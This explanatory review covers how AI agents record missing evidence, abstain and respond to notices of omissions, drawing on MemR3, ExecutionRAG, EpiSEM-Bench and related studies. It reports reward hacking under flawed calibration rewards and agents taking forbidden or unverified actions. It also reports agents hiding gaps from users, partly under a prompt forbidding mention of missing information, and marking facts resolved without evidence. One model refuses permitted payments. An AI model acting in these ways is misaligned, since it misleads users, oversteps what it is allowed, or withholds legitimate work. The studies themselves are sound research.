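Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that some rewards for good calibration give a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. One example is the negative Brier score, which is −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence. A model that has a 60% chance of being right and states 60% confidence gets an average reward of −0.24. If it deliberately answers wrongly and states zero confidence, it gets 0, the highest possible reward.

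Adding 1 point for a right answer removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. A model that honestly reports its chance p of being right then scores p² on average, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36, while a deliberate error still scores 0. Tan and colleagues report that models exploited flawed rewards on practical datasets, while rewards that met their conditions were resistant to exploitation.

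For a search agent, such a confidence still describes the chance that the answer is right, whether the answer comes from retrieved passages or the model's memory. A model that remembers Bong Joon-ho's birth year would get the highest reward by stating high confidence, even if its search had returned only the award passage.

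## How does an agent keep a record of what it has found and what is missing?

Thresholds and training can improve an agent's decision to answer, search or abstain, but a confidence of 40% doesn't show which fact is missing or what to search for next. Several recent systems therefore have the agent keep a gap record, a list of what it has established for a question, the sources for it, and what is still missing.

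### What a gap record contains

A full gap record has one entry for each fact the question requires. Each entry holds the fact's status, the passage that supports it, and a description of anything still missing. Suppose an agent's first search on "When was the director of Parasite born?" returns the director and award passages. The record then lists the director's identity as found and the birth date as missing, until a second search returns the birth passage.

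| After | Required fact | Status | Supporting passage | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search 1 | Director of Parasite | established: Bong Joon-ho | director | nothing |
| Search 1 | That director's year of birth | open | none | Bong Joon-ho's year of birth |
| Search 2 | Director of Parasite | established: Bong Joon-ho | director | nothing |
| Search 2 | That director's year of birth | established: 1969 | birth | nothing |

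After the first search, the record omits the award passage because it supports neither required fact. The agent can use the missing item almost word for word as its next query. If the second search finds nothing, the record doesn't change, and the agent can turn the record's two entries into an abstention that names what is missing.

In most systems, the language model writes the whole record itself, including the list of required facts and the judgements about which passages support them.

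### MemR3: a record that replaces the passages

*Knowing What is Missing* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MemR3, which answers questions about long conversations by searching a store of earlier messages instead of a document collection.

They first define an ideal record. For a question q, let R(q) be the set of facts needed to answer it. After round k, the record consists of the evidence Eₖ (required facts that the agent has established) and the gaps Gₖ (the rest). If Pₖ₋₁ is the set of passages from the latest search, the update rule is:

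Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ ∪ {r ∈ R(q) : some passage in Pₖ₋₁ supports r}

Gₖ = R(q) \ Eₖ

Each round adds newly supported facts to the evidence E, and the gaps G are the required facts still missing from E. For the Parasite question, R(q) contains the director and the director's year of birth. The first search adds the director to E and the second adds the year, which leaves G empty.

Du and colleagues prove that under this rule the evidence never shrinks, every required fact that a retrieved passage supports enters the evidence, and the gaps disappear if the searches eventually find support for every required fact. The proof is short because it assumes that the agent starts with a correct and complete list of required facts and recognises perfectly whether a passage supports one. The theorem does not guarantee that the searches will find the passages. The rule also never removes a fact, so if one passage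 misprints Bong's year of birth and a later one corrects it, the agent has no step for reopening the entry.

In the working system, a language model approximates the rule. After an initial search, it reads the question, the current record and the new passages, rewrites the record, and chooses one of three actions:

- **Retrieve.** The model writes a short query aimed at a gap. Software adds it to the original question and excludes passages that earlier searches returned.
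- **Reflect.** The model reasons about the evidence it already has, for instance to turn "last Monday" in a dated message into a calendar date.
- **Answer.** The model writes a reply from the evidence list.

Software overrides the agent's choice of action in three situations. It makes the agent answer when it reaches its limit of five rounds, search after too many reflections in a row, and reflect when a search returns nothing new.

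After the model updates the record, the software removes the passages from later prompts, which keeps those prompts short. On LongMemEval, a benchmark whose conversations average about 115,000 tokens, MemR3 with GPT-4o-mini used 6,509 tokens per question across all its calls, compared with 109,636 for a model that read the whole conversation. But mistakes can become permanent, because the evidence entries are short notes with no field for the source passage, and the system cannot return to a passage it has discarded.

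### What MemR3 gained, and what its tests leave out

These are the shares of LongMemEval answers that another language model judged correct. The third column is for a method that rewrites its query after each search but keeps no record.

| Model | One search | Repeated searches, no record | MemR3 | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.4% | 63.4% | 72.0% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.8% | 68.4% | 77.2% | 65.4% |
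| GPT-5-mini | 65.2% | 76.4% | 82.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | – | 85.8% | 88.8% |

MemR3 beat both search methods with every model tested on them. The two strongest models did even better when given everything to read, so for them the record mainly saves money.

On LoCoMo, a benchmark with shorter conversations, MemR3 with GPT-4o-mini scored 81.6%, compared with 75.5% for a single search. The score fell to 77.1% without the queries aimed at gaps and to 76.7% without reflection. Keeping the old passages in the prompt lowered it to 68.5%, worse than searching once. In that version the model still answered from the record, so the extra text probably made the model worse at updating the record. None of these tests removed the gap list.

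Du and colleagues also checked the records for 152 LoCoMo questions by hand:

| What happened | Questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The searches missed essential evidence | 23 | 0% |
| The searches found it, but the record lost or distorted it | 24 | 4.2% |
| The record preserved it | 105 | 90.5% |

Bad records therefore caused errors on about as many questions as failed searches did. When people corrected the records using the same passages, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 84.2%.

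These results provide little evidence about abstention, because MemR3 must answer when it reaches its limit, even if its own record lists gaps. The prompt also includes the instruction "Do not mention missing or absent information in this field" for drafting the answer. The agent can therefore accurately record what it failed to find without telling the user. This is common, because most LoCoMo questions ended either after one round or at the limit.

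Du and colleagues tested MemR3 on LoCoMo but followed earlier work in leaving out its 445 adversarial questions, more than a fifth of the total. LoCoMo's designers wrote these as trick questions that a good system should recognise as unanswerable. The score covers only questions where answering is the right choice, so a higher score doesn't show that MemR3 would abstain at the right times.

An agent that abstained whenever its record showed a gap would refuse some questions it could answer. Asked when a woman named Melanie painted a sunrise, the agent found the correct answer, 2022, in the first rounds, but it kept listing the exact date as missing until it reached the limit and had to answer. Ending the search after two rounds without new evidence lowered accuracy on LongMemEval from 72.0% to 66.0%, because later searches sometimes succeeded.

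### ExecutionRAG: the same search tool, with and without a record

An agent may fail to retrieve a passage it needs because its search tools can't return it or because it never sends the right query. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these causes by adding only a gap record to an existing search agent, A-RAG. Both versions used GPT-4o-mini, the same documents and the same search tools. If the version with the record retrieves a passage that the original missed, the search tools must have been able to return it.

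One example is the question "Who married the publisher of abolitionist newspaper The North Star?" The publisher was Frederick Douglass. A-RAG found a passage about William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and used its remaining searches to look into Nell's marriage. ExecutionRAG, the version with the record, entered Douglass in its record at the start and soon found his wife, Helen Pitts Douglass.

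ExecutionRAG searches once before it writes the list of required facts, so that the list reflects what the documents contain. Each entry has one of four states:

- *pending*: the agent has identified the fact but is not searching for it yet;
- *active*: the agent is searching for it now;
- *resolved*: the model judges that the evidence establishes it;
- *retired*: the model has dropped it for a stated reason, usually because new evidence contradicts it.

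The agent picks an open entry, builds a query from the question, the entry and its notes, and updates the record with the results. Ordinary software outside the model keeps each open entry on the list unless the model explicitly retires it, and adds supporting passages to entries but never deletes them. The agent is supposed to answer only when no entry is open. If it reaches its limit of 15 search rounds first, it is prompted to give the best answer the evidence allows and state clearly what remains uncertain.

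Wei and colleagues ran both versions on 1,000 MuSiQue questions with each of two retrievers (embedding models that rank the passages), and sorted the wrong answers by cause:

| Cause of failure | Retriever 1: A-RAG | Retriever 1: ExecutionRAG | Retriever 2: A-RAG | Retriever 2: ExecutionRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieved a required passage | 382 | 234 | 383 | 274 |
| Reasoning error or premature "resolved" mark | 52 | 138 | 45 | 121 |
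| Abstained | 36 | 70 | 69 | 99 |
| The two scoring methods disagreed | 81 | 91 | 80 | 78 |
| All failures | 551 | 533 | 577 | 572 |

Failures from missing evidence fell by 148 with the first retriever and 109 with the second, but total failures fell by only 18 and 5. Wei and colleagues conclude that the record helps the agent find evidence and that the main remaining difficulty is judging whether the evidence is enough.

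The fall in missing evidence is probably smaller than it looks. If ExecutionRAG marked an entry as resolved while a required passage was still missing, Wei and colleagues counted a reasoning error. A-RAG has no entries to mark, so they counted the same mistake as missing evidence. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this difference but don't report how often ExecutionRAG marked entries too early. If ExecutionRAG made as many ordinary reasoning errors as A-RAG, then counting both systems the same way, cases of missing evidence would fall from 382 to 320 with the first retriever and from 383 to 350 with the second. These would still be improvements, but less than half as large as the published ones.

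The rise in abstentions is partly good news, because the number of wrong answers, not counting abstentions, fell from 515 to 463 with the first retriever and from 508 to 473 with the second. This test counts every abstention as a failure because all the questions have answers. The record therefore helps an agent more when wrong answers are penalized more heavily than abstentions.

Accuracy improved much more on some benchmarks than on others. In the main results with the first retriever, it rose from 59.8% to 74.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA but only from 78.6% to 79.8% on HotpotQA. On MuSiQue it rose from 44.9% to 50.2%, although the 533 failures in the table imply a figure closer to 47%. With the second retriever, accuracy on MuSiQue rose by half a point. The record also nearly doubled the cost per MuSiQue question, from $0.0034 to $0.0064.

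### Who decides that an entry is closed?

ExecutionRAG's software can stop the model from omitting a required fact, but the model still decides when that fact has been established. An agent can therefore meet the stopping rule by marking every entry as resolved, even without the evidence, and the record then makes a mistaken answer look fully checked.

Even the stopping rule appears to depend on the model, since an active entry does not always prevent an answer. In the published run for the North Star question, the agent answered while one of its two entries was still active. This did no harm because the entries covered almost the same information (Douglass's marriage and his wife's name).

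A separate checker, such as one of the sufficiency judges described earlier, could take over the decision to close an entry. Judging one entry at a time should be easier than judging a whole multi-hop question. Wei and colleagues suggest training a verifier on the "resolved" marks but have not built one. Each mark names the passages the model relied on, so researchers can compare them with the passages that were required.

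### Typed gaps, checklists and labelled documents

*S2G-RAG* takes the decision away from the model that writes the answer. A separate judge with 3 billion parameters reads the question and the evidence so far, decides whether the evidence is sufficient, and lists any gaps in a fixed format. Its developers trained it on about 2,500 snapshots of unfinished searches, which GPT-4o-mini had labelled. For the Parasite question after one search, a gap might be:

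- category: attribute (the other options are bridge entity, relation, evidence span and other);
- target: Bong Joon-ho;
- slot: year of birth;
- description: the year in which Bong Joon-ho was born.

Software joins the target and slot and adds them to the question to make the next query. The evidence consists of sentences copied exactly from the documents. The model that selects them can return only sentence numbers, so it cannot introduce errors by rewriting them, which is an advantage over MemR3's notes.

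On HotpotQA, the judge wrongly classified the evidence as sufficient in 6.4% of cases and as insufficient in 31.6%. The second figure may be too high, because the test counted evidence as sufficient if the search had found the required documents, but the judge saw only selected sentences, which may have left out the necessary one.

A cautious judge helps little if the system answers regardless of its verdict. S2G-RAG stops after four searches and answers even if its judge still rates the evidence insufficient. In one example, the question was which national historic district lies near a village in Philipstown, New York. The system never retrieved the right document, and the judge rated the evidence insufficient every time, but the system still named the wrong district.

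*FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) uses a checklist. After each search, a prompted model breaks the question into required findings, compares them with all the evidence collected, and lists the confirmed findings and remaining gaps. Another prompt turns the gaps into new queries, for up to three rounds. The final prompt instructs the model to use only the evidence and to state directly if that evidence is insufficient.

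A stronger language model checked the checklist's verdicts on whether the evidence was sufficient. The model rated 72% to 83% of them correct on three multi-hop benchmarks, but only 54% on TriviaQA, where most questions need a single fact. Aghajani Asl and colleagues attribute the low figure to ambiguity about what counts as enough evidence for such questions.

*Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (Dong, Lin and Ding, 2026) organises the record by document instead of by required fact. For each retrieved document, a model writes a label (supportive, contextual or irrelevant), a summary, any relevant extract, and a confidence score. The system keeps irrelevant documents too, as a record of unsuccessful searches. The model then reads the whole collection and lists gaps, conflicts between sources, and directions to avoid, which the system uses to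 form the next query. In the Parasite example, the award passage would stay in the record with the label "irrelevant" or "contextual".

Dong and colleagues' system is the only one of the five with a separate decision to abstain. If gaps remain at the last round, the model checks whether important parts of the question lack support and whether recent searches have mostly returned unhelpful documents. If so, it declines to answer. The rule is sensible, but Dong and colleagues do not report how often the system abstains or whether it does so on the right questions. Their scores measure only how well answers match the reference, so an abstention gets no credit.

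| System | What the record holds | Who writes the gaps | What an open gap triggers | If gaps remain at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemR3 | Short notes and a list of gaps | The main model, revising its previous list | A search or a reflection | Answers without mentioning them |
| ExecutionRAG | Required facts with states, notes and passages | The main model, but software preserves every entry | A search for one entry | Best available answer, with the uncertainty stated |
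| S2G-RAG | Copied sentences and typed gaps | A trained judge, afresh each round | A search built from the target and slot | Answers |
| FAIR-RAG | Confirmed findings and remaining gaps | A prompted model, afresh each round | New queries for the gaps | Answers, or states that the evidence is insufficient |
| Dong and colleagues | Labelled documents, gaps and conflicts | A prompted model, afresh each round | A revised question, split into new queries | May abstain |

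A model that lists the gaps from scratch each round has another chance to notice one it missed, but it can also drop one it had correctly identified. ExecutionRAG's software prevents the model from dropping any fact that is already on the list.

### How much does the record contribute?

Better results than a single search don't show that the record was responsible, since these systems also search more often and filter what they find. The most direct evidence comes from removing parts of a system:

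| System and benchmark | Part removed or replaced | Score with it | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemR3, LoCoMo | Queries aimed at gaps | 81.6% | 77.1% |
| ExecutionRAG, MuSiQue | The whole record | 50.2% | 44.9% |
| ExecutionRAG, MuSiQue | Updates after the first version | 50.2% | 48.3% |
| ExecutionRAG, MuSiQue | The search before writing the list | 50.2% | 48.7% |
| S2G-RAG, HotpotQA | The whole judge | 43.3% | 27.5% |
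| S2G-RAG, HotpotQA | Training of the judge | 43.3% | 39.2% |
| S2G-RAG, HotpotQA | Typed gaps, replaced by free text | 43.3% | 41.5% |

The S2G-RAG scores count only exact matches with the reference answer. Removing its judge causes the largest drop in the table, but the judge also decides when to stop, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from losing the gap list.

ExecutionRAG offers the cleanest test of keeping a record because A-RAG is the same system without one. ExecutionRAG kept about two thirds of its gain over A-RAG on MuSiQue when the agent wrote the list once and never updated it. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from breaking the question into parts at the start, and less from tracking what the agent has found. However, the differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

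Aghajani Asl and colleagues chose not to test FAIR-RAG without its checklist. They argue that the result would resemble existing systems, which FAIR-RAG already beats. But those systems also differ from FAIR-RAG in other ways. The version limited to one round is a partial substitute, because the gaps it finds cannot trigger another search. On HotpotQA, it scored 0.398 on word overlap with the reference answer, compared with 0.447 for the three-round version and 0.370 for the best competing method. So more than a third of the three-round version's lead over that method did not depend on searches triggered by gaps.

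Replacing the labelled summaries in Dong and colleagues' system with raw text lowered its word-overlap score on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 0.642 to 0.572, and discarding the irrelevant documents lowered it to 0.611. Neither test removed the gap analysis.

A gap record does not always improve results. Du and colleagues rebuilt FAIR-RAG from its published prompts and ran it on LongMemEval with six models. With three of them, it did worse than a single search. FAIR-RAG was not designed for conversations, and researchers testing a competitor's method may not get the best out of it, but the result is still a reason to test whether adding a checklist helps.

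### How self-written records go wrong

The list of required facts may be wrong from the start. Melanie's sunrise is a mild example, because the agent demanded an exact date when the year was enough. In one ExecutionRAG run, the agent was asked what year a musician's birthplace became the capital of Texas. It assumed that the city was Houston and made "when Houston became the capital of Texas" its first required fact. When a passage identified Austin as the capital, the agent retired the entry and answered correctly. Without a way to retire entries, it could have kept searching for a date for the wrong city. Questions with false premises cause similar trouble. In an analysis of 200 FAIR-RAG errors, Aghajani Asl and colleagues traced 9% to the step that splits the question into parts, often because that step left a mistaken assumption uncorrected.

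The model may also mark a gap as filled too early. MemR3 was asked when a man named Andrew went rock climbing. A message dated 13 June 2023 said he had gone "last Sunday", which was 11 June. The model recorded 13 June as established evidence and listed no gaps, so the agent stopped and gave the wrong date. The software had also removed the message from later prompts, so the model could not check the recorded date against it. Faulty checklist assessments, including premature conclusions that the evidence was sufficient, caused 24.5% of the FAIR-RAG errors.

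The hardest failure to detect is a gap that the model never identifies. The record at the start of this section has no entry for which "Parasite" the user means, though a 1982 American film has the same title. Both entries in the record can be correct and fully supported while the answer is wrong. In Du and colleagues' notation, if the model works from a list that omits a fact in R(q), the set of gaps can become empty while that fact is still missing. ExecutionRAG's rule against losing entries doesn't help, because it protects only entries the model has written. Open-ended requests such as "summarize all major life changes" make omissions especially likely, because they don't specify which changes count as major.

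None of the five papers measures how often the list of required facts is incomplete. The closest figure comes from FAIR-RAG, where another language model rated the initial sub-questions 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5 on average. That rating combines coverage of the question with relevance and specificity, so relevant, specific sub-questions could score well even if they missed a required fact.

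## Does telling an agent what is missing change its answers?

A record of missing evidence is useful only if it changes what the agent tells the user or does next. Researchers can test this by holding the facts fixed and changing only whether the agent's input states what is missing (an announced omission) or leaves no trace of it (a silent omission). Announcing an omission often changes an agent's behaviour a great deal, but vague notices have much less effect than specific ones, and some models act against an accurate record they have been given.

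### One search result, worded two ways

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied a research assistant for an archive of 17,807 historical documents. One of its search tools returned at most 20 documents. For the year 1920, 4,772 documents matched, but the text the agent received began "Found 20 document(s)". The agent couldn't see the database or the tool's code, so it had no way of knowing about the other 4,752.

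Jeffries found four kinds of fault in how the tools described their results and rewrote each description to fix them. The last two columns give the share of answers that made a claim the evidence did not support.

| Kind of error | Faulty wording | Repaired wording | Unsupported claims, faulty | Unsupported claims, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Searched the FULL text" | only the first 1,000,000 characters were searched | 100% | 8% |
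| Completeness | "Found 20 document(s)" | first 20 of 4,772, the rest not listed | 62% | 0% |
| Uncertainty | page 8 of 14 | estimated page 8 of 14, not confirmed | 100% | 20% |
| Provenance (where an identifier comes from) | Document [1064] | Document [doc:1064] | 100% | 94% |

The table covers 960 answers. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered eight cases of each kind, five times with each wording. The completeness figure starts at 62% because the grading accepted cautious phrasing such as "the search returned 20".

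These are very large effects for a change of wording. The 100% figures don't show how often such errors happen in practice, because Jeffries chose cases where the wording was known to mislead. The agents also saw a single result and had to answer at once, whereas a working agent could search again. Some of the repaired wording added instructions, such as "do NOT tell the user it is absent", to the facts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the facts.

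The wording also determined whether a second model caught the error. Jeffries wrote a false answer for each case and asked three models whether the tool's output supported it. In the scope, completeness and uncertainty cases, the models accepted the false answer all 90 times with the faulty wording and rejected it all 90 times with the repaired wording.

Giving checkers the missing facts did not always stop them from accepting false answers. In a further test on 46 false answers that agents had actually written, checkers that received the missing facts separately still accepted 61% of the answers when asked whether each was "supported", but none when asked whether each was correct.

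### Why the identifier errors persisted

The archive numbers its documents and its page scans separately. In the provenance cases, the user asked for a scan number, but the tool's output had only a document number. Only 7 of the 120 answers with repaired wording correctly stated that the output had no scan number. Most of the others presented the document number as a scan number. The archive's software wouldn't detect this mistake, because all but two of the document numbers are also valid scan numbers for unrelated items.

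Jeffries concludes that identifiers need checks in software, which is sensible when software can catch the mistake with certainty. But the experiment is weak evidence that better wording can't help. For the other three errors, the repaired text explicitly mentioned the gap, which was unsearched text, unlisted documents or an unconfirmed page. The "doc:" label only identified the number that was present, so the agent had to infer that the number the user wanted was absent. Jeffries did not test the equivalent notice, "this result contains no scan number".

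The remaining uncertainty errors fit this explanation. The tool gave two page numbers based on the same guess, one within the document and one within the archive. Only the first had the word "estimated" directly in front of it, and agents sometimes presented the second as certain.

### A hint, a count or a list

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how specific a notice has to be, using 16 kinds of request. One was "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations match, where the agent should ask which one the user means. The table shows how often agents went ahead without asking. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

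| What the search returned | 36 earlier models | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation, no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| One reservation, limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| One reservation and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

The hint had no effect on the earlier models, the count had some effect, and showing both reservations mostly made them stop. Most of these models could report the count correctly when asked separately, but most of those that could still acted in at least a quarter of their runs with the count, so they had read the notice without following it.

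The count helped mainly when it led the agent to look further. Agents rarely took the action after opening the second record, but they took it in about three quarters of the runs where they didn't open it. This is only a correlation, since the agents chose whether to look. But when Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of one model, gpt-oss-120b, from low to high, it opened the second record in over 90% of runs, up from under 10%, and took the action in fewer than 5%.

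The newest models responded even to the vague note, as long as it was in the search result. But the note also kept them from proceeding when only one reservation existed, so the user would have had to answer an unnecessary question. A count of the reservations avoids this because it shows whether there is more than one.

No model can solve the problem in the first row by asking more often only in the cases that call for it. Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent will act without asking equally often whether one record matches or two, if everything it can read is the same in both cases. A general instruction to be cautious makes the agent ask more often in both.

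### Detecting a gap or reading a notice

A high abstention score may show only that a system can read notices of missing evidence. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (Andrew, 2026) demonstrates this with synthetic patient notes. Two systems had to decide whether a diagnosis came before, after or at the same time as the start of a treatment, or abstain. One was a classifier built on BioClinicalBERT, a small language model for medical text, and trained to abstain when evidence was missing. The other was Mistral Small 3.2, a general-purpose model with 24 billion parameters and no training specific to the task.

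In the first test, the classifier answered 98.7% of ordinary notes and abstained on 99.0% of notes labelled as lacking the evidence. Mistral abstained on 83.5% of such notes. But each of these altered notes contained one of three markers: a fixed text saying that the records did not specify the order of events, an added sentence saying that the time cue had been omitted, or a visible mask in place of a time word. A program that only searched for these markers would have abstained on all 2,000 altered notes.

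The markers mattered more than the evidence. In 579 notes, the software found no time words to mask, so it added the sentence about an omission and changed nothing else. The classifier had originally answered all 89 of these notes in its test set and got 84% right, so most of them evidently still contained the information it needed. It answered only three after the sentence was added.

Andrew then had a language model delete the evidence without leaving any notice. For comparison, the same model reworded notes but kept the evidence. The table shows the share of notes that each system answered before and after each change.

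| Change to the note | Classifier | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Notice added, evidence left in place | 100% → 3.4% | 58.9% → 0% |
| Time word replaced by a visible mask | 96.7% → 0% | 85.3% → 78.6% |
| Evidence silently removed, no clue found | 100% → 100% | 75.6% → 27.7% |
| Evidence silently removed, some hint of the order left | 97.7% → 100% | 65.1% → 68.8% |
| Note reworded, evidence kept | 98.6% → 95.7% | 72.3% → 72.1% |

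The classifier did not abstain on any of the 81 notes with silently removed evidence, although its accuracy on them fell from 93.8% to 59.3%. It had apparently learned to recognise the markers during training.

Mistral did detect some silent omissions. The drop from 75.6% to 27.7% probably overstates this ability, because Mistral had also judged which edits removed the evidence successfully, so the sample over-represented notes it found unanswerable. When some hint of the order survived, Mistral answered as often as before, but its accuracy fell from 85.1% to 38.4%. Always choosing the most common relation in the full set of notes would have scored 35.4%. Notes with surviving hints are the closest match to partial retrieval, where the text suggests an answer without supporting it.

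Neither system is a frontier model, and the notes are artificial, so the rates may not carry over to other settings. But the same problem affects any abstention test that replaces a deleted passage with "[passage removed]". Such a test shows whether the system follows the notice, but very little about whether it would detect the gap without it.

### What stopped agents from acting

An agent that issues refunds or shares files can do more damage with incomplete evidence than one that only answers questions. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, took 43 simulated tasks that each called for one such action and made a decisive record unavailable. They tested three agents, built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, and then added one further change at a time. These are the numbers of tasks in which the agent still acted:

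| Condition | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record withheld | 23 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 23 of 43 |
| Plus a warning that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 21 of 43 |
| Plus an urgent request | 18 of 43 | 18 of 43 | 23 of 42 |
| Plus the relevant tool results, presented to the agent | 18 of 43 | 14 of 43 | 13 of 43 |
| Plus the requester's assurance that the record was satisfactory | 6 of 43 | 10 of 43 | 6 of 43 |

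The explicit warning had no clear effect. All three agents acted less often when shown the relevant tool results, although the reduction was statistically clear only for Qwen.

The agents acted least often when the requester told them that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. This is surprising, because an assurance might be expected to make an agent less careful. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents respond more to a claim that conflicts with their evidence than to missing evidence alone. The assurance may have made agents less likely to act than the warning did because it identified the particular record that was missing, while the warning was about missing evidence in general.

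Zhao and colleagues found something similar in tasks such as deleting a folder. The tool counted one item in the folder, but 27 earlier models still deleted the folder or took the equivalent action 67% of the time. When the user added "It is empty", the rate fell to 28%, perhaps because the models had a specific claim to check. But a false claim from the user can also make models more likely to act. When users in the reservation tasks added "There is only one", the rate of acting rose from 65% to 78% among 18 models, although the tool had counted two.

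Some changes made agents search more without making them more careful, so many searches in a log are poor evidence that an agent took missing evidence seriously. Withholding the decisive record raised the average number of queries to the affected tool from 1.1–1.3 per task to 1.7–2.6. Adding irrelevant records to the tool results raised the number of lookups by about one per task but did not clearly change how often agents acted. In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the decisive record, the agent had called the tool that should have supplied it.

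The withheld-record test didn't include the strongest models, but they had a related problem in the main benchmark. When Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted in single-action tasks, they hadn't yet collected all the required evidence 39–50% of the time.

### Giving agents a way to recover the facts

The agents in that test had no way to obtain the withheld record. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a tool that returns every missing fact when the agent asks for it. The benchmark has 300 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the user requests a payment of $42,800. The approver's limit is $30,000 in the first version, which forbids the payment, and $50,000 in the second, which permits it. The ordinary policy lookup silently leaves out the limit, so the agent can't tell the two versions apart unless it uses the recovery tool.

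The first two columns below cover runs in which the action was forbidden. The third shows how access to the tool changed the share of tasks with a forbidden action. The fourth shows the share of cases in which the agent recovered the facts and then acted correctly in both versions.

| Model | Used the recovery tool | Acted without the missing facts | Change in forbidden actions | Right in both versions |
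|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 91.7% | 0.8% | −36.3 points | 58.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.4% | 0.7% | −18.0 points | 30.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 48.4% | 7.0% | −18.0 points | 21.4% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 43.2% | 38.0% | −12.0 points | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 16.3% | 72.0% | −3.3 points | 3.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 1.7% | 74.7% | −0.7 points | 0.0% |

Access to the tool reduced forbidden actions for all ten models in the study, though the weakest gained little because they rarely used it. For the others, some of the benefit may have come from being offered the tool rather than from using it, since a model offered a tool for recovering missing facts can infer that some are missing.

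Agents that recovered the facts didn't always make good decisions. MiMo-V2.5-Pro obtained the facts in 43.2% of the runs where the action was forbidden, but it handled only 16.2% of those runs correctly from start to finish. GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake and often refused permitted actions. In one run it learned that an invoice was unpaid and that an earlier payment had been reversed, so the payment was allowed, but it stopped to ask whether the invoice belonged to the right supplier. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 are small, fast models, and larger models from the same companies may do better.

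### Records that agents read but did not follow

An agent can also ignore a record it wrote itself. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gave agents a procurement plan and then asked for its steps out of order. Under the plan, the agent should perform each step once unless the user ordered it again. Sometimes the user mentioned a finished step with a new work-order number but didn't ask the agent to redo it. The right response was to confirm that the step was complete.

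In one condition, Qwen3-235B kept a ledger of which steps were done, cancelled or still to do, and software showed it the ledger on every turn. It worked through 128 ten-step projects and 128 fifteen-step projects, without step-by-step reasoning. It sometimes wrongly repeated a step that the user had just mentioned. The ledger already marked that step as done in 24 of 26 such cases in the ten-step projects and in all 20 in the fifteen-step projects.

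The ledger still seemed to help. Agents using it completed 70% of the ten-step projects without any error, compared with 55% when software showed them an accurate checklist they hadn't written. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing a status influences an agent more than reading one. The evidence for this is weak, because the main scoring counted a step as repeated whenever the reply contained a valid booking line, even if the agent was declining to repeat the step. When the scoring allowed for such refusals, the checklist's success rate rose to 79%, and the ledger's advantage over a version of the checklist was no longer statistically significant.

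A gap record can fail in the same way. ExecutionRAG, for example, once answered while an entry in its record was still open.

An agent may not tell the user about a gap even when a tool result shows it. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier models a tool for undoing the action, so that an agent could reasonably act first and mention the second matching record afterwards. When the search had counted two records, 12 of the 13 models acted, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the second record in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

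### Showing, instructing and refusing

Zhang and colleagues also compared four setups, ordered from weakest to strongest, to test the same kind of record. In the first, the agent had only the conversation. In the second, it saw an accurate checklist. In the third, software identified which step the user meant and added an instruction such as "already done" to the user's message. In the fourth, the software also refused any step that the record ruled out. The table shows the share of ten-step projects completed without error.

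| What the agent had | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Accurate checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Instruction about the current step | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Instruction, with forbidden steps refused | 98% | 98% | 95% |

When the agent did not reason step by step, telling it what the record implied for the current request helped much more than showing it the whole record. Jeffries' most effective repairs were similarly specific. Step-by-step reasoning closed much of the gap between telling and showing, so a strong reasoning model may need less explicit help.

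The position of the instruction mattered too. When the researchers moved it from the user's message to the system prompt, Qwen3-235B's success rate fell from 84% to 39%. The ineffective warning in Lin and colleagues' experiment was also a system-level message, so its position, as well as its vagueness, may have weakened it. The newest models in Zhao and colleagues' test likewise responded more to a limit stated in the search result than to one stated in the tool's description.

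The best-supported remedy for errors about scope, completeness and uncertainty is therefore a specific notice in the tool's output, close to the fact it qualifies. Such notices are also relatively safe, because a search tool can report exactly where it stopped and often how many items matched. An agent needs this coverage information before it can answer "no".

Notices that depend on a judgement are riskier because models may follow a notice even when it is wrong. When another model reworded the users' requests, Zhang and colleagues' software sometimes matched a request to the wrong step. The success rate fell from 92% to 58% with instructions and from 100% to 78% with refusals, but stayed about the same with the conversation and the checklist. Andrew's classifier also followed wrong notices, refusing to answer when the notes still contained the evidence.

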